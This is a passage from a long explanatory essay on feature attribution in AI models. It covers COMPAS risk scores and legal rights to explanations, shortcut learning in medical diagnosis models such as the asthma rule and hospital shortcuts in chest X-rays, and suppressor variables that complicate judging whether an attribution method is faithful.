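Northpointe disputed the analysis, arguing that the score is right about equally often for both groups. ProPublica's own figures support this. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) reported in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* that the score was right for 59% of white defendants and 63% of black defendants. A group of criminologists went further, concluding in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had failed to show any racial bias in COMPAS. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how the reporters had built their dataset. The mistake raised the share of people in the data who reoffended from 36.2% to 45.1% but had little effect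 on the error rates in the table.

Those error rates don't show how COMPAS produces its scores, so the reporters also fitted a regression that predicted whether a defendant would get a higher-risk rating. After adjusting for criminal history, later offences, age and sex, they found that black defendants were 45% more likely to get one. This was an attempt at attribution without access to the model. Like LIME, it approximated the real formula with a simpler model, but it did so for all the defendants at once rather than for a single prediction. Such an approximation can match the scores well while relying on different features.

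Rudin and colleagues argue that this is what happened. They started with people who had no criminal history and whose current arrest was their first, because these people should have the lowest possible raw scores for their age. If the company's formula were right, their scores would fall by the same amount with each year of age. Instead, the amount varied with age. For general reoffending, each additional year lowered the raw score by about 0.056 up to age 33, 0.032 from there to 50, and 0.021 after that.

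On this estimate, being 25 instead of 40 adds about 0.66 to the raw score, while being 51 instead of 66 adds only about 0.32. Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on average than white defendants, so a regression that gets the shape of the age effect wrong can attribute to race points that come from youth. After subtracting their estimate of the age effect, Rudin and colleagues tried to predict the rest of each score with and without race as a feature. Their most accurate method had a typical error of 0.520 without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history.

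They also found surprisingly little sign that the general score depended on criminal history, although the company's guide, which the Wisconsin court had relied on, describes criminal history as the main input. This finding is less certain, because the researchers had none of the answers about work, education or drug use, and they had counted charges where COMPAS counts arrests, as Northpointe pointed out. When they redid the analysis with arrests, a clearer relationship with criminal history began to appear.

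The result for age has held up better. Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description and that transformations of the variables were beyond the guide's scope, which comes close to conceding the point. Three researchers needed a public database and several assumptions to learn this much about a formula that the company could have published. An individual defendant still could not learn from their work how many points came from each input.

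### What each side could do with an attribution

After a parole board turned him down, a prisoner named Glenn Rodríguez found a mistake on his COMPAS form. According to Rudin and colleagues, he couldn't get the decision changed because he couldn't show that the mistake had affected his score. The best remedy for a known mistake is to correct the entry and run the program again. An attribution helps earlier, by showing a defendant which entries are worth checking. If 1% of entries are wrong and the mistakes are independent, about three-quarters of 137-entry forms will contain at least one.

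Attribution could also help a defendant contest the weight given to a correct entry. If Loomis had known how much his answers about work added to his score, he might have argued that they added too much.

The main problem for a judge is the risk of counting the same fact twice. Loomis's judge cited his criminal history and then said that his high risk scores reinforced that assessment. If the scores came mostly from his criminal history, they repeated that evidence, but if they came mostly from his age or job prospects, they added new evidence, perhaps of a kind the judge would not have wanted to use. Judges often treat youth as a reason for leniency, while COMPAS treats it as a risk factor. A judge who reduces a sentence because the defendant is 19 and then increases it because of a high score may therefore be undoing the reduction without knowing it.

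Rudin and colleagues describe a related difficulty with facts that the program leaves out, such as a defendant having just joined a drug treatment programme. A judge who doesn't know how many points the score gives for age or past crimes has no way to compare the treatment's importance with theirs.

An appeal court would want to know whether the sentence rested on a forbidden ground. Loomis also objected that COMPAS took account of his sex. The two sides could not agree on how it did so, because neither had seen the formula. Loomis claimed being male counted as a risk factor. The state said the program scored everyone the same way and then compared men with men and women with women.

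An attribution for the final score of 1 to 10 could have largely settled this by showing whether being male raised or lowered Loomis's score. It would raise the score if the program treats being male as a risk factor. It would probably lower the score if the program only compares men with other men, because men tend to have higher raw scores, so the same raw score ranks lower among men than among women. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence without finding out which account was true. It held that taking account of sex makes the scores more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

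Race would be harder to check, since it isn't one of the inputs. The court would need the attributions for inputs that may stand in for race, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage, and data on how the answers vary by race. Brennan told Angwin and colleagues that a score becomes less accurate if it leaves out items that correlate with race, like poverty and joblessness.

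Attribution cannot establish whether the extra accuracy justifies using those items. It could show that joblessness added two points to a score, but not whether joblessness should count towards a prison sentence. It also could not show whether an entry is true, since a record of 12 arrests raises the score by the same amount whether or not the arrests happened. Even a perfectly faithful attribution for every defendant in Broward County would not change the error rates in ProPublica's table.

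Secrecy is a weaker objection to attribution than to publishing the formula. Single removal, LIME and Shapley values only require running the program on altered inputs, which the company could do itself. But if the formula is a weighted sum of its inputs, attributions for enough defendants would reveal the weights. Rudin and colleagues would prefer that courts use a formula simple enough for anyone to read.

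### Criminal courts in 2026

Guidance now mostly covers other tools. In March 2026, the Council on Criminal Justice, a US policy organisation, published a framework for agencies deciding whether to adopt an AI system. The council's follow-up, *Critical Case Studies* (September 2026), works through three hypothetical examples, none of which is about sentencing. In one, police use AI to draft reports from body-worn camera audio. In another, public defenders use general-purpose AI for research and for drafting motions. The third is about AI tools that classify people in state prisons.

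Prison classification is the most similar of these to COMPAS, and a prisoner could ask the same questions about it that Loomis did about COMPAS. A drafted police report has no single score to divide among the inputs, so the definition of attribution applies only after someone chooses what to explain.

These tools have spread widely. The Center for Justice Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence and the Justice System* describes AI at almost every stage of the process, from facial recognition to therapy bots on prison tablets. Older scores also remain in use. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* covers four years of scores at a New Mexico jail, where one COMPAS scale predicts misconduct in custody.

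### Legal duties to give reasons

Outside the criminal courts, some people already have a legal right to an explanation. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated the customer's credit too poor. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in case C-203/22 that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, required Dun & Bradstreet to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that let the customer understand which personal data it had used and how (the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

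Disclosing the algorithm would not be enough, since most people could not understand it. The Court of Justice of the European Union suggested that it could be appropriate to tell the customer to what extent different personal data would have changed the result. Single removal is closer to this than Shapley values are, because it measures how the result would change, while Shapley values divide credit for the result among the features. A list of contributions alone might therefore not meet the standard.

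The ruling also treats trade secrets differently from Loomis. A firm that wants to keep something secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the firm's interests against the customer's. National law may not impose a blanket ban on access to trade secrets. The ruling would not have helped a European defendant in Loomis's position, though, because the GDPR does not cover how criminal justice authorities handle data.

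Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that this right applies even when a human makes the final decision. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and assessing the risk that someone will reoffend.

It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and moved the date for high-risk systems on that list to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. But Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the original proposal as delaying Chapter III of the Act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. One could therefore argue that the right has existed since August. However, the right covers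 only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in Chapter III, so it would be unwise to count on the right before December 2027.

In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must send an *adverse action notice* stating the principal reasons. Congress introduced this duty in 1976, partly to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain themselves. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two recent changes, neither of which removed the duty. In 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew guidance that had confirmed that the duty applies in full to complex algorithms, and in 2026 a new rule changed other parts of the regulation.

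The official interpretation of the regulation says that a lender's stated reasons must accurately describe the factors it actually considered or scored, and must include every principal reason. This is close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. An American denied a credit card therefore has a clearer right to reasons than Loomis had to an explanation of his risk score.

The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it can choose its own method for selecting the reasons. The official interpretation gives two examples. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or below the average of all applicants. These two baselines can produce different reasons.

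### How a bank might choose its reasons

Shanklin and colleagues examined a procedure for writing these notices that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed and the bank later applied to patent. The procedure first groups related features into factors an applicant would understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with a reference profile that the model would approve, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among the factors. The score is the log-odds of default, which rises as default becomes more likely. The factors with the largest values become the stated reasons.

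The choice of reference profile affects the result. The bank's researchers illustrated their procedure with a strong applicant, at the favourable 75th percentile on every feature. Shanklin and colleagues argue for an applicant close to the approval line instead, which the procedure also allows. The notice is supposed to explain why the rejected applicant did not qualify, and a comparison with an excellent applicant may highlight weaknesses that many successful applicants share.

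Attribution is harder when factors interact. In an example from the paper, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 to the score, but neither adds anything without the other. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other factors are.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in score from correcting this factor alone |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
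| Heavy use of credit | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would name late payments and inquiries, but correcting either of the other two factors would lower the score by more. Suppose the applicant needs the score to fall by 3.5 to qualify, and the record of credit use is wrong. Correcting it would get the loan approved, but the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

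Ranking the factors by their individual effects would solve this problem but create another. If the 4 points applied when *either* factor was bad, and both were, correcting only one would not remove the penalty. Both factors would get zero, and the notice would leave out the largest penalty in the application. The two penalty rules work like the earlier AND and OR models.

Shanklin and colleagues do not think the law settles which ranking is right. Shapley values suit a notice meant to divide responsibility for a refusal without counting any effect twice. Individual effects often suit a notice meant to help the applicant find mistakes or improve the next application, provided the bank has not retrained its model by then. The notice has to serve both purposes with the same short list.

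A test of faithfulness would not necessarily help the bank choose, either. Shanklin and colleagues worked out which test the procedure implies. The test resets various groups of factors to the reference values and measures how closely the fall in score tracks the share of a notice's reasons in each group. Among notices of a given length, the one listing the factors with the largest Shapley values always does best. If the bank adopted this test, it would rate its own notices as the most faithful possible for their length, including the one that never mentions credit use.

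## Why attribution is wanted in medical diagnosis

If a model relies on the wrong feature, a bank may refuse a good applicant, but a hospital may send home a patient who needs intensive care. In the mid-1990s, researchers realised that some of their own models could have led a hospital to make this mistake.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models the researchers tried. On one dataset, the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method. The AUC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better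 than guessing and 1 is perfect.

The researchers also tried a less accurate program that learned readable rules. One rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This was true of the patients in the data because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment reduced their risk below that of other patients. But a model that used this pattern to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home, where their risk would have been much higher.

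Testing the models on more patients from the same data could not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care. Suppose 5% of asthmatics die with intensive care and 20% would die without it. A doctor deciding whether to send an asthmatic home needs the 20% figure, but the test data would show a 5% death rate, so correcting the model would have lowered its measured accuracy.

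The researchers made this discovery without attribution. They read the rule in one model and inferred that the neural networks had learned it too. They knew several ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without asthmatics, but they had no good way to find out what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for example, the networks might recommend sending them home too. They chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

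Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the project's datasets, which covered 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 had died. They trained a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The model had one term for each of 46 features and 10 pairs of features. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so anyone can read off how much it raises or lowers a patient's risk compared with the average, without a separate attribution method. The model was still slightly more accurate than a random forest (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.846).

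The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because patients with these conditions get care earlier. So did a missing result for a common blood test, probably because doctors don't order it for people who look healthy. That pattern would no longer hold if a hospital began testing everybody.

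Whether the asthma pattern is a fault depends on how people use the model. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, calls the original model correct for a health insurer but says it needs repair before it guides treatment. An insurer wants to know what happens to patients under the usual care, and asthma becomes a shortcut only when the model's score can change that care.

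A faithful attribution for one of the neural networks would probably have shown the problem, but only to someone who looked at patients with asthma. For those patients, it would have given asthma a negative number. For patients without asthma, the number would have been close to zero, assuming that most patients in the baseline didn't have asthma either. A developer who checked a few typical patients could easily have missed the problem.

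### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

Asthma was a named entry in the patient's record, but a shortcut in an X-ray can be any pattern of pixels, so a developer can't find it by checking a list of features for ones that look odd.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three US sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both to detect pneumonia, then tested each network on new patients from the source or sources it was trained on and on patients from elsewhere.

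The network trained at NIH had an AUC of 0.750 on new NIH patients and 0.695 at Mount Sinai. The one trained at Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.802 on new Mount Sinai patients and 0.717 at NIH. The network trained on both had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana. The Indiana figure is imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the drop was statistically significant.

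The likely reason is that pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in the NIH images (1.2%). A rule that rated every Mount Sinai patient as riskier than every NIH patient, regardless of their lungs, would have had an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test set. A network could use that rule only if it could tell the hospitals apart, so Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital. It was correct for over 99.9% of the images from each one.

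They also tested this explanation directly by assembling groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two training hospitals, and varying how common pneumonia was at each while keeping the overall rate at 5%. When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When pneumonia was roughly ten times as common at one training hospital as at the other, the network did better on new patients from those two hospitals, but not on patients from Indiana.

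Attribution had only a supporting role in this study. The researchers divided X-rays into a grid of 49 regions and mapped which ones helped show the hospital an X-ray came from. Many regions did, and the labels that mark the patient's left or right side could be particularly influential. But these maps explained the network that identified hospitals, so they don't show that the pneumonia network relied on the labels.

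The maps also suggest that attribution can miss some shortcuts. If the clue to the hospital is spread across the whole image, for example in its contrast, a saliency map for the pneumonia network could highlight the lungs even though the network was using them to identify the hospital. A developer could then wrongly conclude from the map that the network relied on signs of pneumonia.

In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) made saliency maps for networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including text markers. The networks also did worse at new hospitals, but the researchers argue that testing at another hospital isn't enough, because some shortcuts work there too. The best reason to use attribution as well as outside tests is that a poor result elsewhere doesn't show what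 is wrong, and a good result doesn't rule out a shortcut.

### Showing a doctor which part of an image mattered

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that attribution could help doctors as well as developers. If a network bases a diagnosis on an image, showing the doctor which part of the image affected the diagnosis could help the doctor understand the network's strengths and weaknesses and compensate for them.

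"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" applies integrated gradients to an existing network that grades the severity of diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that affects the eyes, from photographs of the retina. It uses a black image as the baseline and overlays the attributions on the photograph, with positive ones in green and negative ones in red. The attributions are concentrated on a few small spots that appear to be lesions. The edges of the lesions are positive and the interiors negative, which the researchers took to mean that the network focuses on the boundaries.

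They hoped that eye specialists could use such pictures to decide borderline grades, build trust in the network and get ideas for further tests. A specialist who had overlooked a small lesion could benefit from having it pointed out. But the paper includes only one photograph and no trial with doctors. The attribution is plausible because it matches visible lesions, but overlap with an expert's markings can't establish that it is faithful. The red interiors could also confuse a doctor, who might think the network treated the middle of a lesion as a sign of health.

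### What developers, clinicians and patients need

A developer looking for shortcuts in a model needs attributions for many patients, including unusual groups such as asthmatics. A false alarm wastes some time, but the developer can check for one by retraining the model or testing it at another hospital. An attribution method that is wrong about some patients can still be useful if it reveals a pattern.

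A clinician usually can't change the model and has to decide whether to follow its advice for one patient. The clinician's most useful resource is information that the model lacks. A doctor who sees that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk, and who knows why asthmatics usually survive, can disregard that part of the score. To support this decision, the attribution has to be correct for that patient, including whether each feature raised or lowered the risk.

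Caruana and colleagues give an example of what a clinician could learn from attribution. They trained the same kind of additive model on 195,901 patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Two patients each had a predicted probability of about 93%. For the first, the four largest contributions came from the number of earlier hospital stays, including 19 in the past year. For the second, the six largest came from drugs that suggested aggressive chemotherapy. Those six together added 1.54 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds of returning by about 4.7.

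The scores are nearly identical, but these patients probably need different kinds of help. A doctor can't tell from the contributions what that help should be. Caruana and colleagues stress that their model is not causal, so the doctor shouldn't conclude that stopping the drugs would keep the second patient out of hospital.

A patient or a regulator may care more about whether a diagnosis had an acceptable basis than about how the features rank. Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, propose a way to check this. They start from *critical symptoms*, findings that are enough on their own for a clinician to make a diagnosis. They then look for minimal sets of the patient's features that guarantee the model's diagnosis, whatever the values of the other features. If any such set omits the critical symptom, they count the diagnosis as misaligned with clinical reasoning,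 even if it is correct.

Under the OR model, either fever or a rash alone guarantees a score of 1. If fever is the critical symptom, a patient with both fails the check because the rash would have been enough. The check seems too strict, since a doctor can also have two sufficient reasons for a diagnosis. But it gives a regulator a definite answer about what the diagnosis depended on, which a Shapley value of ½ doesn't.

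### What US guidance says about reviewing the basis

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees medical devices, which can include software. Under a 2016 law, some software that advises health professionals doesn't count as a device. The FDA's nonbinding guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026), explains how the agency interprets the law's four conditions for this exemption.

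One condition for software to avoid device regulation is that it must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on the recommendations when deciding about a patient. This condition applies even if the software is complex or proprietary, but it does not give clinicians a general right to an explanation.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the condition by stating the software's purpose and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how the algorithm generally works, what data they relied on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should present relevant information and point out problems such as missing data.

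None of these recommendations requires a number for each feature. A developer could describe the pneumonia model's method, its 14,199 patients and its AUC without mentioning asthma. A doctor might then be able to judge whether those patients resembled their own, but would have no warning about the most dangerous thing the model had learned. An attribution could provide that warning as part of the information about the individual patient.

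The FDA does not think software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet this condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. Software that analyses medical images fails a separate condition, so the X-ray and retinopathy networks would remain devices however well their results were explained. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is also a device.

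### Which evidence a medical language model uses

Diagnostic AI is now good enough that a doctor may struggle to judge its advice without help. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports a study in *Science* that compared the company's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians on simulated cases that required asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

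A doctor who overruled such a system whenever they disagreed with it would often make the diagnosis worse. But the system was still wrong in 17% of the very hard cases and 20% of the emergency ones, and the doctor would need some way to recognise those errors. Knowing which evidence led to the diagnosis might help.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis*, tested how five smaller language models use evidence. They split each case into separate findings, such as a symptom, a risk factor or a statement that the patient has no chest pain. They gave each model different combinations of these findings, along with a list of possible diagnoses. For each combination, they measured the *margin*, or how strongly the model favored one diagnosis over its closest competitor. On the main dataset, they used eight findings from each of 500 cases, giving 256 combinations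 per case.

They looked for interactions, where findings together have an effect that they don't have separately. For two findings, with v as the margin, the interaction is

v(both) − v(first only) − v(second only) + v(neither)

When computed from the score instead of the margin, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the AND model and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the OR model. It therefore distinguishes two models that have the same Shapley values. A negative interaction is not necessarily a fault, since two signs of the same disease can be redundant.

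Five medical reviewers judged 130 of the strongest interactions without knowing which model had produced them. They considered 111 valid, 8 questionable and 11 invalid. Some of the invalid ones involved findings that should have made little difference. For example, the absence of recent travel increased support for an asthma attack, and information about the patient's skin increased support for a hernia in the groin. The researchers had deliberately included many suspicious interactions, so 11 in 130 should not be used to estimate how often models misuse evidence.

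Scoring findings one at a time would have revealed none of the 11 faults, and scoring them in pairs would have revealed four. This is partly true by definition, because an effect that needs three findings can't appear when each finding is scored alone. But a doctor who saw only a list of single-feature contributions could miss this kind of fault.

A strange interaction also doesn't prove that the diagnosis depends on it. When Liao and colleagues removed the skin information from a hernia case, the model favored hernia more strongly. In another case, they removed a family history of myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. One model still ranked that disease first, but by a much smaller margin, while another model changed its diagnosis.

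The results also depended on how they altered the input. In most tests they deleted findings, but they repeated some tests with the words "not specified" in place of each deleted finding. For one model, this reduced suspicious interactions from 1.38 to 0.15 per case. Much of that model's apparent misuse of evidence may therefore have come from the deletions.

The models had between four and eight billion parameters and were right in only 55% to 74% of cases on the main dataset, so the results may not apply to a system like MAI-DxO. Such a system would also be harder to audit this way because it chooses which questions to ask, and a list of findings leaves out the effect of the questions it never asked.

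### Testing visual attribution on chest X-rays

Vision-language models take an image and a question and answer in words. In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested whether 11 attribution methods could find the part of an X-ray that such a model had used. They chose six open models because some of the methods need access to a model's internals.

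They started with X-rays on which experts had drawn boxes around abnormalities, and asked each model whether a given abnormality was present. An expert's box doesn't show what the model used, so they kept only the cases that passed three checks:

1. The model answered correctly.
2. Its answer changed when an image-editing program removed the abnormality from the box.
3. Its answer stayed the same when the program edited the rest of the image.

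This left 3,940 cases, 1,880 of them with direct yes-or-no answers and the others with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers turned each attribution into a box and compared it with the expert's. Their main measure was the area that the two boxes shared, as a percentage of the area that they covered together. These are some of the averages for direct answers on the three datasets:

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
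|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 11.7 | 9.4 | 13.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5 | 8.5 | 20.3 |
| Removing one patch at a time | 22.2 | 13.6 | 20.6 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2 | 7.7 | 22.7 |
| MedFocus (new) | 54.3 | 14.9 | 33.0 |

Gradient-weighted attention did best among the existing methods on two of the datasets because its boxes were so large that they contained nearly all of the expert's region. On ImaGenome, only 39% of the area inside the boxes was relevant. A doctor would learn very little from an explanation that highlighted most of the X-ray.

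MedFocus, the researchers' own method, is a version of single removal that uses parts of the body as features. It locates 11 regions, such as the left lung and the outline of the heart, and blanks out each one or certain groups of them. It then selects the region or group whose removal most reduces the probability of the model's original answer. An advantage is that the doctor gets the name of a body part. But MedFocus had its largest lead on ImaGenome, which is also where its regions come from, and on VinDR-CXR it barely beat removing one patch at a time.

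The older methods also scored low partly because of how the researchers turned each map into a box. When they tuned the cut-off for each method and model, the average score for integrated gradients rose from 13.2 to 26.4, closing about half the gap with MedFocus, which averaged 37.9.

This comparison leaves out many correct answers. On ImaGenome, Gemma3-4B, a small general-purpose model, directly answered about 85% of the questions correctly, but only 3% of the questions passed all three checks. MedGemma-4B, which has medical training, answered only 58% correctly, but 20% of the questions passed. The questions all concerned abnormalities that experts had marked as present, so a model could have answered them all correctly by always answering yes, without using the X-ray. A correct answer could also fail the checks because the model had used real evidence outside the expert's box. Xiong and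 colleagues give the example of the heart's size relative to the chest, which a box may not capture.

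## Why a strange attribution does not show whether the model or the method is at fault

Xiong and colleagues could grade attributions for chest X-rays only because they had first selected cases where they knew roughly which part of the image the model had used. Someone looking at a single saliency map in a hospital doesn't know which part the model used. If the map highlights a mark in the corner instead of the lungs, something seems to be wrong, but the map alone doesn't show whether the model relied on the mark or the method wrongly attributed the prediction to it.

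Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to test attribution methods empirically, but every test they could think of failed to separate faults in the model from faults in the attribution method or side effects of altering the data. So they turned to axioms.

Suppose a map for a pneumonia network highlights the hospital's mark on an X-ray. The model or the method could be at fault, but possibly neither is. The method may have covered the mark with a black square and run the network again, and the score may have changed because the network was not trained on X-rays with a black square in the corner. In that case, the network may be fine on real X-rays, and the method has correctly measured its response to an unreal one. Something like this probably happened to Liao and colleagues, who found that one model's apparent misuse of evidence mostly disappeared after they changed how they deleted findings.

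Leaving altered inputs aside, there are four combinations of model and method:

| | The method is faithful | The method is unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **The model relies on the lungs** | The map highlights the lungs, and the reader rightly trusts the model | The map may highlight the mark, and the reader suspects a sound model |
| **The model relies on the mark** | The map highlights the mark, and the reader finds the fault | The map may highlight the lungs, and the reader trusts a faulty model |

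A highlighted mark can therefore come from a bad model or a bad method, and highlighted lungs can come from a model and method that are both good or both bad.

### How a plausible picture can hide a fault

The bottom-right case is the most dangerous because people usually stop investigating when the map highlights the lungs, whereas a strange map would prompt them to look further. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a radiologist reading a mammogram would probably trust an AI's cancer diagnosis if told that it was based on the same patch of tissue the radiologist had picked out. But a method that always highlighted the most conspicuous lump would earn that trust for any model, even one that ignored the lump.

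A heatmap can overlap with a lesion simply because of the structure of the image or the way someone prepared it, according to *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans. Developers can make the problem worse by trying several methods and keeping the one whose pictures look most sensible. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) point out that SmoothGrad's inventors presented it as an improvement on the plain gradient because its maps are less noisy and easier to read, although nobody had shown that a correct map should be smooth.

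A supplier may also deliberately design a model so that its explanations mislead.

### How much a highlighted mark is worth as evidence

A developer might accept that attribution maps are sometimes wrong and still treat a highlighted mark as a warning. That warning is less reliable the more often the method highlights marks that the model ignores.

Suppose that 10 of 100 pneumonia models rely on a hospital's mark, and that the attribution method highlights the mark for 80% of the models that rely on it and 40% of the models that don't.

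| | Mark highlighted | Mark not highlighted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the mark | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Does not rely on it | 36 | 54 | 90 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The method flags 44 models, and only 8 of them (18%) rely on the mark. That is better than choosing at random, which would be right 10% of the time. But a developer who knew the method catches 80% of the bad models could easily assume that 80% of the flagged models are bad.

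The flags are unreliable mainly because the method highlights the mark for 40% of the sound models. If it did so for only 5% of them, about 64% of its flags would be right. If it did so for 80%, a flag would be no evidence of a fault in the model, because the method would highlight the mark equally often whatever the model had learned. The real rate can be high. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) found in *Feature salience* that methods highlighted watermarks on photographs whether or not the model had learned to use them.

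A developer can't work out these rates on ordinary data. Counting false alarms requires knowing which models rely on the mark, and the attribution was supposed to reveal that. Zhou and colleagues imagine a cancer centre that prints a small timestamp on its X-rays, which show cancer far more often than those from a general hospital. Developers who suspected the timestamp could compare the model's predictions with and without it, without needing a saliency map. They use maps because they can't anticipate every artefact of this kind.

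A map is therefore more useful for suggesting what to test than for judging the model. The developer can test the 44 flagged models one by one, although this means altering images, which carries the risk described above. The two bad models that passed are a bigger problem because the developer has no reason to look at them again.

### A strange attribution when nothing is wrong

The table of four cases assumes that a sound model relies only on features that look relevant. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, show with a very simple example that it may not. One sensor records the brain signal of interest, z, mixed with a disturbance, d, such as the heartbeat. A second sensor records only the disturbance:

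x₁ = z + d

x₂ = d

The perfect model for z subtracts the second sensor's reading from the first's, F = x₁ − x₂. Suppose z = 1 and d = 3. The sensors read 4 and 3, and the score is 4 − 3 = 1, which is correct. With a fixed baseline of zero for both sensors, gradient × input, single removal and Shapley values all give attributions of +4 for x₁ and −3 for x₂, which add up to the score.

But x₂ contains no information about z. A feature that improves a prediction without being predictive itself is called a *suppressor*. The patient's breakfast was the suppressor in Martin and Haufe's diabetes example.

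The −3 attributed to x₂, the sensor that records only the heart, is faithful to the model, because replacing x₂ with zero would change the score from 1 to 4. The model also needs the sensor, because if the developer removed it to "repair" the model, the heartbeat would contaminate every prediction. A neurologist who expects a good model to use only features that are informative on their own might wrongly conclude that the model had learned a shortcut or that the method was broken.

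It's also hard to describe what the model does with the heartbeat. Suppose the heartbeat d rises from 3 to 5. Both sensor readings rise by 2, so the score is still 1, but the attributions grow to +6 and −5. The model relies on the second sensor to keep its score from depending on the heartbeat. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe and colleagues say such examples call into question what it means for a model to "use" a feature.

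A suppressor can even get more weight than the informative feature. In another example from Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, the task is to tell two conditions apart using two channels. The first channel has a correlation of 0.83 with the correct answer, and the second has a correlation of 0.04. The best linear model combines them to reach a correlation of 0.92, and it gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The researchers warn that a surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong part of the brain.

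Looking only at the highest-ranked features therefore won't generally solve the problem, as *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) also concludes. Changing the method usually won't solve it either. Haufe and colleagues list gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, integrated gradients and SHAP among the methods that can give credit to suppressors. SHAP can do this with either marginal or conditional replacement. If z and d are independent, average zero and vary in the same way, the best guess for z from x₁ = 4 alone is 2, and from x₂ alone it is 0. The conditional Shapley values are then +1.5 and −0.5, so the suppressor's share is smaller but not zero.

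Haufe and his co-authors consider this a defect. They want a non-zero attribution to guarantee that the feature is statistically associated with the target, which is what the model predicts. For linear models, the 2013 paper gives a way to convert the weights into numbers that measure how strongly each channel reflects the signal. In the heartbeat example, these numbers are 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂.

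These numbers suit the surgeon but not an engineer who wants to know what will happen if the second sensor comes loose. The guarantee also has a drawback when features interact. Suppose people have a disease if they carry exactly one of two gene variants, and half the population carries each variant, independently of the other. Neither variant alone is associated with the disease, so the guarantee would require both to get zero, although together they determine who has the disease. Martin and Haufe themselves acknowledge that interactions can create information that no variable shows on its own.

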